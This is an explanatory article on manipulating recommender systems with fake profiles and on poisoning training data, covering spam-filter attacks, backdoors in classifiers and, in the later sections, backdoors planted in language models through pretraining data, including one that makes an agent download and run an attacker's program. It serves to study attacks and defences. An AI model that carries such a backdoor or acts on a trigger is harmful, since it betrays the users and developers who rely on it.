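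A sudden wave of hostile ratings may come entirely from real people. In 2008, many players gave the video game *Spore* bad reviews on its Amazon page to protest its copy protection. Presumably most were separate people with a real complaint. Their ratings may have misled a recommender about how enjoyable the game was, but treating the ratings as an attack and removing them would have silenced genuine customers.

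Better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish data on attacks for fear of helping attackers, as Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* notes. Percentages from laboratory experiments are no substitute. On a site with 100 million users, a 1% attack would take a million accounts, but an attacker might need far fewer to take over the neighbourhoods of one small audience. However, a larger site also has more honest users with very similar tastes, so a fake profile has to match a user more closely to displace honest neighbours. A small public data set can't show which effect is larger.

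### Using fake neighbours to learn someone's ratings

Attackers can also use fake profiles to extract users' private information rather than to change recommendations. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues described such an attack on a user-based recommender in *You Might Also Like* (2011).

Suppose the system recommends items that a user's ten nearest neighbours liked, and an attacker knows eight films that Alice has rated. The attacker creates ten fake users and has each of them rate those eight films. Each fake's nearest neighbours should then be the other nine fakes and Alice. The fakes have rated nothing else, so any other film the system recommends to them must come from Alice's private history.

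Calandrino and colleagues estimated that about eight known items would be enough in a data set with hundreds of thousands of users, because few people have even a short list of choices in common. Attackers can often find that many in public reviews or social media posts. If the site allows users to change old ratings, the attacker can also reuse the same fakes against someone else. Calandrino and colleagues didn't test this attack, but they did test one that needs no fake users, in which the attacker watches how public lists of related items change over time.

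Frey, Guerraoui and colleagues tested the attack in *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack* (2015), using the MovieLens data with 943 users, ten fakes and ten neighbours per user. The attack worked much less well than expected. When the attacker knew less than half of the target's ratings, the fakes had almost no chance of getting exactly the neighbours they needed. When the attacker knew 30% of the ratings, about a quarter of the fakes still had the target as a neighbour, but they also had other real users as neighbours, whose films confused the results. Even when the attacker knew half the ratings, fewer than half of the guesses about the rest were right.

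The reason was that all but 45 of the 943 users had a perfect match with at least one other real user, who could take a place in the fakes' neighbourhoods. The software compared two people only on the films that both had rated, so it counted them as perfectly similar if they agreed on those few films, however different the rest of their histories were.

This protection is partly an accident of the formula, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists of ratings. If two people have only one film in common, the formula gives them a perfect score even if one rated it 1 and the other 5. Requiring more films in common would probably improve recommendations, but it would also remove many of these false doubles and expose more people. Boutet, De Moor and colleagues (2018) compared several similarity measures and found that they behaved very differently under such attacks. They proposed a new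 measure that, in their tests, best balanced recommendation quality with protection against the attacker's guesses.

The attack also works badly against many people at once. When Frey and colleagues created ten fake profiles for each of a quarter of the users, fakes aimed at different users entered each other's neighbourhoods and displaced the targets, so accuracy fell sharply. The attack therefore suits someone who already knows a lot about one person, such as a suspicious employer or spouse, better than someone who wants to collect everyone's ratings.

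## Which defences protect a collaborative filter from fake profiles?

A site can try to remove fake profiles, train its recommender to limit the influence of any single rating, or make users earn influence by giving ratings that prove helpful. Removing fakes works against careless attackers, but those who know what the detector measures can usually evade it. Limiting each rating's influence helps only while real profiles heavily outnumber fakes. Some systems in which users earn influence provably limit the total harm from almost any attack, but this guarantee doesn't protect any particular item.

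### Detecting unusual profiles

In 2005, Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed an early detection measure called *rating deviation from mean agreement*. For a user $u$ who has rated $n_u$ items, it is

$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_i\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{t_i} ,$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item $i$ and $t_i$ is the number of ratings it has. Dividing by $t_i$ gives more weight to disagreements about obscure items, which are easier to manipulate and which often appear in fake profiles with random fillers.

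Suppose an honest user has rated 50 films, each with 200 ratings, and differs from each film's average by 0.8 stars. The user's score is 0.004. If a fake profile deviates by the same amount but half its films have only ten ratings, its score is 0.042.

In practice, the scores of honest users and fakes overlap, so the site has to choose a threshold. Suppose honest users' rescaled scores follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and fakes' scores have the same spread but an average of 2. A threshold of 1.6 catches 91% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2.3% of honest users. If there are 100 fakes and 9,900 honest users, the site flags 91 fakes and about 225 honest users.

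An attacker who knows the measure can use popular films as fillers and give them ratings that deviate by a normal amount. The fakes' scores then look like everyone else's, and the same threshold catches only about 2.3% of them. The fakes' ratings of the target film may not reveal them either, because those ratings shift the average used for comparison. If seven honest users give a film an average of 2 and 25 fakes give it 5, the new average is 4.34, so the honest ratings look more unusual than the fake ones.

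### Comparing users with each other

Mehta, Hofmann and Fankhauser proposed a different detector in *Lies and Propaganda* (2007). It measures how closely each pair of users' likes and dislikes move together, counting unrated films as neutral. *Principal component analysis* then finds the main patterns of taste, called components, and gives each user a weight in each one. Honest users with common tastes get large weights. Fakes with random fillers have little in common with real users, so their weights are small. If $x_{k,u}$ is user $u$'s weight in component $k$, the detector calculates

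$$s_u=x_{1,u}^2+x_{2,u}^2+x_{3,u}^2$$

and flags the users with the lowest scores.

The ranking doesn't show how many users are fake. If the operator flags the 50 lowest-ranked users and only 10 fakes exist, at least 40 of the flagged users are honest. These users are likely to have few ratings or unusual tastes.

Popular fillers help attackers evade this method too. On a site with 1,682 films, a fake profile with 100 random fillers shares about six films with an honest user who has rated 106. If half of that user's ratings are for the 200 most popular films and the fake takes all its fillers from those 200, they share about 26. If the fake also rates those films near their averages, its likes and dislikes resemble those of many real users.

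One program often produces many fake profiles, so a site can also look for groups of profiles that share too many ratings or rate the same item within a few hours. This can catch fakes that look normal individually. To avoid detection, the attacker can vary the filler ratings and spread the ratings over several weeks, although that may be too slow to promote a film in its opening week. An attacker with access to public profiles can also copy real people's ratings and add only a rating for the target, which leaves very little for a detector to find.

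### Limiting the pull of each rating

Matrix factorisation usually minimises squared errors, so a rating's pull on the model grows in proportion to its distance from the prediction. A robust loss limits this pull. For an error $e$, the *Huber loss* is

$$\rho(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le\delta\\[2pt] \delta|e|-\tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{if } |e|>\delta .\end{cases}$$

Once the error exceeds $\delta$, moving the rating further away doesn't increase its pull.

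Consider again the film that four horror fans rated 2. The model predicts that another such fan would give it 2.2 stars. Fake users who look like extreme horror fans now give it 5. With $\delta=0.5$ and the users' numbers fixed, the predictions are:

| Fake users | Squared loss | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.47 | 3.77 |

The robust loss removes most of the effect of one fake profile. With three fakes, the loss makes the attack more effective, because the model starts to fit the fake ratings and treats the honest ones as outliers. Three fakes can outweigh four honest fans because each fake's extreme profile gives it twice the influence of an honest fan.

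A robust loss can also reduce accuracy when all the ratings are genuine. Suppose ten horror fans rate a film, seven giving it 2 and three giving it 5. The average is 2.9, and the squared loss predicts 2.91. The Huber loss predicts 2.31 because it gives less weight to the three ratings of 5. A larger $\delta$ would reduce this error but give fake ratings more influence.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, describe how each new defence leads to a new attack, and propose a recommender with provable resistance to fake profiles. Their recommender trains many models on random subsets of users and combines their recommendations by voting. If 1,000 users include ten fakes, about 35% of subsets of 100 users contain no fakes, compared with 82% of subsets of 20. Smaller subsets are therefore safer, but they give each model less data to learn from.

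For a given number of fake profiles, the proof guarantees that a minimum number of a user's original recommendations stay on the list. This is useful against someone who wants to ruin the recommendations generally. It helps less against a seller promoting a product, because if the proof guarantees eight of the ten places, the product could still take one of the other two.

### Algorithms that learn from their mistakes

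The choice of algorithm also affects how much harm fakes can do. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compared nearest-neighbour methods with a class of algorithms that they call *linear*. A linear algorithm learns a probability distribution over users' tastes. If a fraction $r$ of the profiles are fake, the distribution it learns is

$$P=(1-r)P_{\text{honest}}+rP_{\text{fake}} ,$$

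where $P_{\text{honest}}$ and $P_{\text{fake}}$ are what it would learn from each group alone.

Each film a user rates gives the algorithm more evidence about which part of the mixture describes that user better. Suppose half the profiles are fake, and the honest part gives each of the user's actual ratings a probability of 0.8 while the fake part gives it 0.4. Each rating then doubles the odds in favour of the honest part, and after ten ratings the odds are 1,024 to 1.

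This leads to a general limit. The mixture gives any series of ratings at least $1-r$ times the probability that the honest data alone would give it. Yan and Van Roy measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and average it over a user's first $n$ predictions. They prove that

$$\text{distortion}\le\frac1n\ln\frac{1}{1-r} .$$

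The total distortion over all $n$ predictions is therefore at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$, or 0.69 if half the profiles are fake, however many films the user rates. The limit holds even if the attackers collude and know all the honest ratings. For yes-or-no predictions with 10% fakes, manipulation lowers average accuracy over the first 22 ratings by at most five percentage points, for example from 80% to 75%. With 50% fakes, it takes 139 ratings to guarantee the same five-point limit.

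Nearest-neighbour methods have no such general limit. Yan and Van Roy construct an example in which all honest users agree about which films are good, but each has rated only some of them. An attacker copies every honest profile and fills the gaps in each copy with wrong ratings. The copies agree with the honest users on everything the honest users rated, so the system still selects the copies as neighbours. Whenever it predicts a rating for a new good film, one-third of the neighbours give the wrong answer, and this fraction doesn't fall however many films the user rates.

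Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings of 500 films. They trained them on 4,000 honest users and added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fakes that promoted half the films. When rating histories were long, a linear algorithm and a similar one called naive Bayes were much less distorted than the nearest-neighbour method. Naive Bayes was also the most accurate without fakes, so robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. None of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own system.

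The guarantee covers the average prediction for the average honest user, so it doesn't rule out large distortions for a small group. Suppose 1% of honest users are horror fans, and 1% of all profiles are fakes that imitate them and promote one film. Fake and honest profiles then have about equal weight in predictions for someone with a horror fan's history. If the honest profiles alone would predict a 10% chance that this person likes the film, the fakes raise the prediction to about 55%. The average distortion across all users remains tiny because the attack affects so few of them.

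### DSybil: trusting voters who helped before

DSybil, which Yu and colleagues designed for sites such as the news recommender Digg, keeps a separate record for each user of how much to trust every other identity. Every identity starts with zero trust, and DSybil doesn't try to work out which accounts are fake. Each story is either good or bad for a given user, and other people can only vote in favour of a story.

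For each story, DSybil adds up the trust of everyone who voted for it. The story has enough support if the total is at least 1. With the settings that Yu and colleagues use, DSybil then works as follows:

1. If any stories have enough support, it recommends one of them. Otherwise it picks a story at random.
2. If Alice finds the story bad, it halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If Alice finds it good and it didn't have enough support, it divides 0.5 units of trust equally among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of all the story's voters.
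4. If Alice finds it good and it already had enough support, nobody's trust changes.

Suppose Bob is one of ten people who voted for the first good story Alice reads. Each voter gets 0.05 units of trust, which then doubles to 0.1. If Bob's votes help in the same way four more times, his trust reaches 1.6, and his vote alone then gives a story enough support. If 10 billion fakes had also voted for that first story, Bob would have received almost no trust and would need about 35 helpful votes instead of five. Fakes can therefore slow Bob down, but multiplying their number by a million adds only about 20 to the helpful votes he needs.

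The fourth rule stops fakes from gaining trust by voting for stories that Alice would have seen anyway. Without it, every fake could build up full trust this way and then use it to promote a bad story. The rule also lets attackers keep honest voters from gaining trust. If fakes with enough trust vote for a good story, they push it over the threshold and its honest voters gain no trust, though Alice still gets a good recommendation.

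Attackers also lose trust when they promote bad stories. When a bad story reaches the threshold, its voters lose at least half a unit. Attackers can gain at most 1.5 units from a good story that Alice reads, and only if it didn't have enough support. Each such good story therefore gives them enough trust for at most three bad recommendations.

### How many bad recommendations get through

The guarantee depends on *guides*, honest people who share Alice's taste. Let $D$ be the smallest number of guides who together voted for a fraction $f$ of the good stories, and let $p$ be the smallest share of stories that are good in any round. If each story has at most $W$ honest votes and $M$ Sybil votes, the expected number of bad stories that Alice reads is at most

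$$\frac{1+2p}{pf}\,D\,\big\lceil\log_2 4(W+M)\big\rceil .$$

Suppose half the stories are good, three guides cover 60% of the good ones, and each story has at most 30,720 honest votes, the largest number in Yu and colleagues' Digg data. With up to 10,000 Sybil votes per story, Alice reads at most 360 bad stories on average. With up to 10 billion, she reads at most 720 on average. Yu and colleagues also prove that, apart from a constant factor, no algorithm can guarantee less harm in the worst case.

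The limit is useful only if a few guides cover most of the good stories. Yu and colleagues checked this with a year of Digg data, with 44.7 million votes from about 497,000 users. Even if only 1% of users shared Alice's taste, fewer than five of them covered 60% of the stories. If all users had voted equally often, covering that share would have taken at least 240 users. The number was so low because a few users voted very often, though it stayed around five after Yu and colleagues removed the 100 most active.

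They then calculated what a botnet of a million machines could do. They assumed that Alice read 20 stories a day, that half the available stories were bad, and that the botnet cast up to 10 billion votes per story. At most about 12% of the stories she read would be bad, compared with half if she chose at random. The limit would fall to about 6% if she had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to about 4% if she had used it for a month. They calculated these upper limits by applying the proof to real voting patterns, because nobody knows the most damaging attack.

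DSybil can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities over time, but only if the number voting on any one story is limited. It also requires each story to be either good or bad for a given user. Yu and colleagues say this means it can't yet handle sites such as Netflix and Amazon, where people expect finer ratings. Its guarantee covers bribed and stolen accounts, because they count these as Sybil identities in the proof. This is useful on a site like Digg, where a market in paid votes had already developed.

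### The Influence Limiter

Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter, from 2007, also makes raters earn influence, but it works with an existing recommender's predictions. As Resnick and Sami explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), it processes the ratings of an item in the order they arrive, much as a market processes trades. Each rater has a reputation $R_j$ with the user who receives the recommendation. Let $\tilde q$ be the predicted chance that this user will like the item before the system counts rater $j$'s rating, and let $q$ be what the recommender would predict afterwards. The limiter moves the prediction only part of the way:

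$$\tilde q_{\text{new}}=(1-\beta_j)\tilde q+\beta_jq,\qquad \beta_j=\min(1,R_j) .$$

When the user later rates the item, with $x=1$ for good and $x=0$ for bad, the reputation changes according to whether the rating reduced the error:

$$R_j\leftarrow R_j+\beta_j\left[(x-\tilde q)^2-(x-q)^2\right] .$$

Neither squared error can exceed 1, so a rater loses at most $\beta_j$, and their reputation never falls below zero. A rater's total harm is therefore at most the good they have already done plus their starting reputation. If $n$ identities each start with a reputation of $c/n$, their combined net damage is at most $c$.

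Suppose $c=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, so each rater starts with a reputation of 0.001. An honest rater repeatedly changes the recommender's prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 for items that turn out to be good. Each rating reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.01, so the rater's reputation grows by 24% each time and reaches full influence after 33 ratings. Protecting against a million identities would raise that to 65 ratings. Before the rater reaches full influence, the limiter discards part of the information they provide.

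Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that every system with this kind of protection must discard some honest information. In the worst case, the amount it discards from each honest rater grows in proportion to $\log(n/c)$. The proof uses attackers who guess at random. Among a million accounts that guess whether a user will like each film, about one will get 20 in a row right by luck, so even a perfect record of 20 can't earn much trust. With no limit on the number of accounts, the system would have to ignore everyone. DSybil is consistent with this result because it limits how many Sybil identities vote on each story.

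### Good behaviour as an investment

Both systems need to know whether a recommendation was good. The user can judge this and an attacker can't do it for them, which gives these systems an advantage over a centre that collects sensor reports. But someone who rates one film a month would take nearly three years to give the 33 verdicts in the example above. The site could combine feedback from people with similar tastes, but fake accounts could then join the group and give false verdicts. Yu and colleagues suggest using signals such as how long Alice spends reading a story, which require no effort from her but are less reliable.

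An attacker can also earn influence honestly and then misuse it. In one of Yu and colleagues' simulated attacks on DSybil, fake profiles repeatedly voted for good stories for five days and then bad ones for one day. This schedule did more harm than the others they tried, but less than the proven maximum.

The Influence Limiter likewise lets an account improve predictions for 30 films and then use the reputation it earned to promote a bad one. The user is hardly worse off overall, because the earlier predictions were better. Resnick and Sami argue that attackers have no incentive to attack if the damage is limited. That is convincing for vandals who want to ruin the recommendations, but less so for a seller who cares about one product and may be willing to submit 30 honest ratings to promote it.

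The limiter's guarantee also covers only a rating's immediate effect. A rating can change how the recommender processes later ones, for example by making a group of fakes look more similar to the user. Resnick and Sami left this problem open, though they consider it a more serious threat to recommenders than to markets because an attacker who knows the algorithm can predict these effects.

Paul Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) describes a theoretical protocol for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. The protocol limits the harm from each malicious user, and its guarantee holds simultaneously for several groups with incompatible preferences. The worst-case loss to each honest user doesn't depend on the total number of users.

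### Recent tests

The hardest test for a defence is an attacker who knows how it works and designs fake profiles to get past it.

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines which items users choose as well as how they rate them. It first flags suspicious users with lightweight behavioural checks, then uses a small language model to assess from the items' titles and descriptions whether each user's activity makes sense. The detector worked against six kinds of attack and against methods that were new to it. This is encouraging, but an attack designed to fool the detector would be harder to catch than one that is only unfamiliar. An attacker who expected this check could choose filler items that fit together, for example by copying a real user's list.

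Keeping its algorithm secret gives a site some protection, because attackers who don't know which recommender it uses have to design their fake profiles against a substitute model. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that reduces this protection. In a test of an older attack on MovieLens data, the share of users who saw the target films in their top ten rose by 32% when the site used the same model as the attacker, but by only 16% to 22% with three other models. The new method repeatedly alters the substitute in the way that most weakens the attack, then improves the fakes against the altered version. In experiments on three data sets, this made the fakes work better on models the attacker hadn't seen.

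### What platforms say they use

Companies say more about protecting public ratings than about protecting personalised recommendations. Amazon tells shoppers that its star ratings aren't simple averages, and that it considers how recent a review is and whether the reviewer bought the item there. The film site IMDb publishes weighted averages and keeps the exact method secret so that it stays effective. Since 2019, the game shop Steam's default scores have excluded reviews from periods when many people were posting about something other than the game. Those reviews remain visible, so a protest like the one over *Spore* could continue without lowering the score.

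Giving more weight to verified purchases makes each fake rating cost about as much as the product, but a seller can refund the buyers. Yan and Van Roy point out that a recommender limited to purchase data would also lose useful information from page views, which far outnumber purchases.

Keeping a defence secret makes it harder for attackers to design profiles that evade it, but they can still probe the system with their own accounts. Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from testing the defence, so the public has little evidence of how well it works beyond what the company chooses to report.

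## How does poisoned training data change a model, and which defences have held?

Poisoned training data gives a model false evidence, and a small amount can have a large effect if nothing in the honest data contradicts it. An attacker therefore needs few examples to change how a filter treats a rare word, or how a language model responds to an odd string of characters. Defences have worked well against some attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. Attacks that target a single message or use a hidden trigger are much harder to stop, because ordinary accuracy tests don't detect them.

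### How SpamBayes scores words

The spam filter SpamBayes has public code, so researchers could work out exactly how poisoned mail changes it. It sorts messages into legitimate mail, spam and "unsure", using counts of how often each word appeared in earlier mail. Suppose the training mail contains $N_S$ spam messages and $N_H$ legitimate ones, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ of them contain the word $w$. The word's raw spam score is

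$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H} .$$

A score near 1 suggests spam and a score near 0 suggests legitimate mail. A word that has appeared only once or twice is weak evidence, so the filter pulls its score towards a neutral value $x$:

$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s+N(w)} ,$$

where $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word and $s$ sets the strength of the pull. To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words with the scores furthest from 0.5, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines the rest into one score for the message. By default, a message that scores up to 0.15 is legitimate, one above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is unsure.

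### The dictionary attack

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) carried out the rogue filter attack on SpamBayes by sending it spam that contained a whole dictionary. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels, because the messages are spam and a careful user labels them correctly.

Suppose an inbox contains 500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, and an attacker adds ten dictionary messages. With $x=0.5$ and $s=1$, the scores of three words change as follows:

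| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| A client's name | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| A new colleague's name | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The common word's score hardly changes, because 100 legitimate messages outweigh ten false ones. The new name's score goes from neutral to a strong sign of spam, and it would reach the same value in an inbox of a million messages if none of them contained the name.

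Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and a list of the 90,000 most common words on the discussion network Usenet, which includes slang and misspellings. They also simulated an "optimal" attack containing every word that could appear in the victim's mail. Barreno and colleagues later repeated the tests with about 1,000 training messages, 1% of them from the attacker. Legitimate mail then fared as follows:

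| Attack | Classified as legitimate | Unsure | Classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Optimal | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The 1% figure understates how much data the attacker supplied, because dictionary messages are very long. In an earlier test with 10,000 honest messages, 204 Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the honest mail combined. A filter could refuse to train on such long messages, but an attacker could then split the word list across many shorter ones.

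### The focused attack

A *focused attack* aims to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. The rest of the victim's mail arrives normally, so the victim has little reason to suspect an attack.

The attack can work even if the attacker guesses only part of the target message. In Nelson and colleagues' test with a 5,000-message inbox and 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the target messages. The scores of the guessed words rose a lot, while the scores of the others fell only slightly.

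### Reject On Negative Impact

The same researchers proposed a defence called *Reject On Negative Impact*, which tests whether a new message makes the filter worse before adding it to the training data. It needs an initial set of mail with reliable labels. In the 2010 version, the filter tests each new message as follows:

1. It sets aside 50 messages from the initial set for calibration, half of them spam.
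2. From the rest, it draws three pairs of samples, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz.
3. For each pair, it trains one classifier without the new message and one with it, then compares their accuracy on the quiz.
4. It averages the change in accuracy over the three pairs, separately for spam and legitimate mail.
5. It repeats the test with the calibration messages to learn how much an ordinary message changes accuracy.
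6. It rejects the new message if either average is more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages.

This defence rejected every dictionary message, and the filter again classified 95% of legitimate mail correctly. It also rejected about 3% of harmless messages. Without an attack, these rejections reduced accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95%, but accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some rejected messages were confusing examples.

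It did much worse against focused attacks. It rejected only 7% of attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. The quiz measures average accuracy on 100 old messages, and a focused attack is designed to affect one future message that may resemble none of them. The table shows how often the target message still counted as legitimate:

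| Words guessed | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

The defence also made training about 100 times slower in an unoptimised test, and it may reject genuine examples of a new kind of spam that looks like legitimate mail. An alternative that needs less computation is to adjust the filter's cut-offs after an attack has raised the scores of all mail. Nelson and colleagues found that this kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but left almost all spam in the "unsure" category when 1% of the training data was poisoned.

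### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

The dictionary attack relies on a person's understanding of SpamBayes. A more general approach is to calculate which poisoned data would do the most harm. If $D$ is the honest training data, $D_p$ the poison and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p}\;E(\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L(D\cup D_p,\theta) .$$

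The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which the defender picks the parameters that minimise the loss $L$ on all the data. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the poison that makes some measure of error $E$ as large as possible after that training. When an optimisation algorithm designs fake rating profiles to attack a recommender, it works on a two-level problem of this kind.

For example, suppose a detector gives files a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and sets its cut-off halfway between the average harmless file and the average harmful one. The harmless training files score 0, 1 and 2 and the harmful ones score 7, 8 and 9, so the cut-off is 4.5. The attacker can add one file with score $z$ that the defender will label harmless. Training then moves the cut-off to

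$$\frac12\left(\frac{3+z}{4}+8\right) .$$

The attacker's best choice is $z=10$, which raises the cut-off to about 5.6. A harmful file that scores 5 now gets through.

Real models rarely have such a simple formula. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio and colleagues solved the problem for a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Their attack starts with one false training point and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that most increases the error on a separate set of examples. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single such point raised the error on handwritten digits to 15–20%. This is a worst case because the attacker has to know both the learning algorithm and its training data.

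The choice of $E$ determines the kind of attack. $E$ can measure errors on all inputs, as in the attack on the support vector machine, or on a single input, as in the focused attack. To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses an $E$ that rewards errors on inputs with the trigger and penalises errors on all others.

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

A simple backdoor in an image classifier uses a small white patch as its trigger. The attacker adds the patch to some training images and labels them all "7", so the model learns to classify any image containing the patch as "7".

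Developers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on images it hasn't seen. If none of those images has the patch that triggers a backdoor, a model with the backdoor can score as well as one without it. The defender could add triggers to the test images, but would have to guess which ones. Even if the defender knew the trigger was five lower-case letters in a text, there would be almost 12 million possibilities.

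Checking the labels by hand may not help either, because in a *clean-label* attack every poisoned image contains the trigger but is correctly labelled. The attacker makes the object harder to recognise, so the model relies more on the trigger.

### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, in a vast collection taken mostly from the web. In *post-training*, developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Early research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For the biggest models, that is more text than an attacker could practically control.

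Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so larger models received more text. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

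A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with *perplexity*, which shows how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 is like choosing each token from 50 equally likely options.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, and the trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this gave it no visible protection.

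This may be because clean text without the trigger provides no evidence about what should follow it, so adding more doesn't contradict the poison, as with the new colleague's name in the SpamBayes example. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

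"Near-constant" is approximate. With only three document counts tested, the minimum number needed could be anywhere between 100 and 250 at each model size, so it might more than double from the smallest model to the largest. But the backdoors appeared at similar points in training at every size, especially with 500 documents, so a large hidden trend is less likely.

In the pretraining tests, the models learned to write gibberish or, in a separate experiment, to switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues tested harmful behaviour only by poisoning post-training data, which taught models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In those tests too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they didn't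 test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. They also didn't test models above 13 billion parameters.

The result also doesn't apply to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

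$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^a ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained. For an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, the share of poisoned data therefore still matters.

### Backdoors after post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more harmful backdoor through post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

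They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a certain AI company, which could appear in a user's own request without any action by the attacker. After all the post-training, the agents produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for these shares of prompts:

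| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works is reasonable when the attacker needs to succeed only once, but it gives much higher figures than testing a single attempt. An agent with an 8% chance of running the command at each attempt would score 93%.

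These figures are for poisoned documents that described the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note in a software log. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent were much less effective. When trained on them, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger and 0% with the rare string. Prose is also harder to filter out because it has no distinctive format. The poisoned models were as capable as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

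This attack used far more poison than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts for each. This was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. Still, the backdoor was much less reliable than Souly and colleagues' despite using ten times as many documents, which suggests that 250 is not a general threshold for harmful behaviour.

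Other evidence on post-training points the opposite way. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues used poisoned data to make models favour one company over a competitor. After clean instruction training, larger models kept less of the effect, with about 40% remaining at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted during instruction training worked more than 90% of the time in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Clean *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then stopped the backdoor from working. Preference training hardly affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor, however.

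The experiments show that a developer can't assume clean post-training will remove a backdoor. They differ in the backdoor's behaviour, when the poison was added and how success was measured, so they don't establish which of these determines whether a backdoor survives.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean training data can even make a backdoor possible. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name Michael, and never otherwise.

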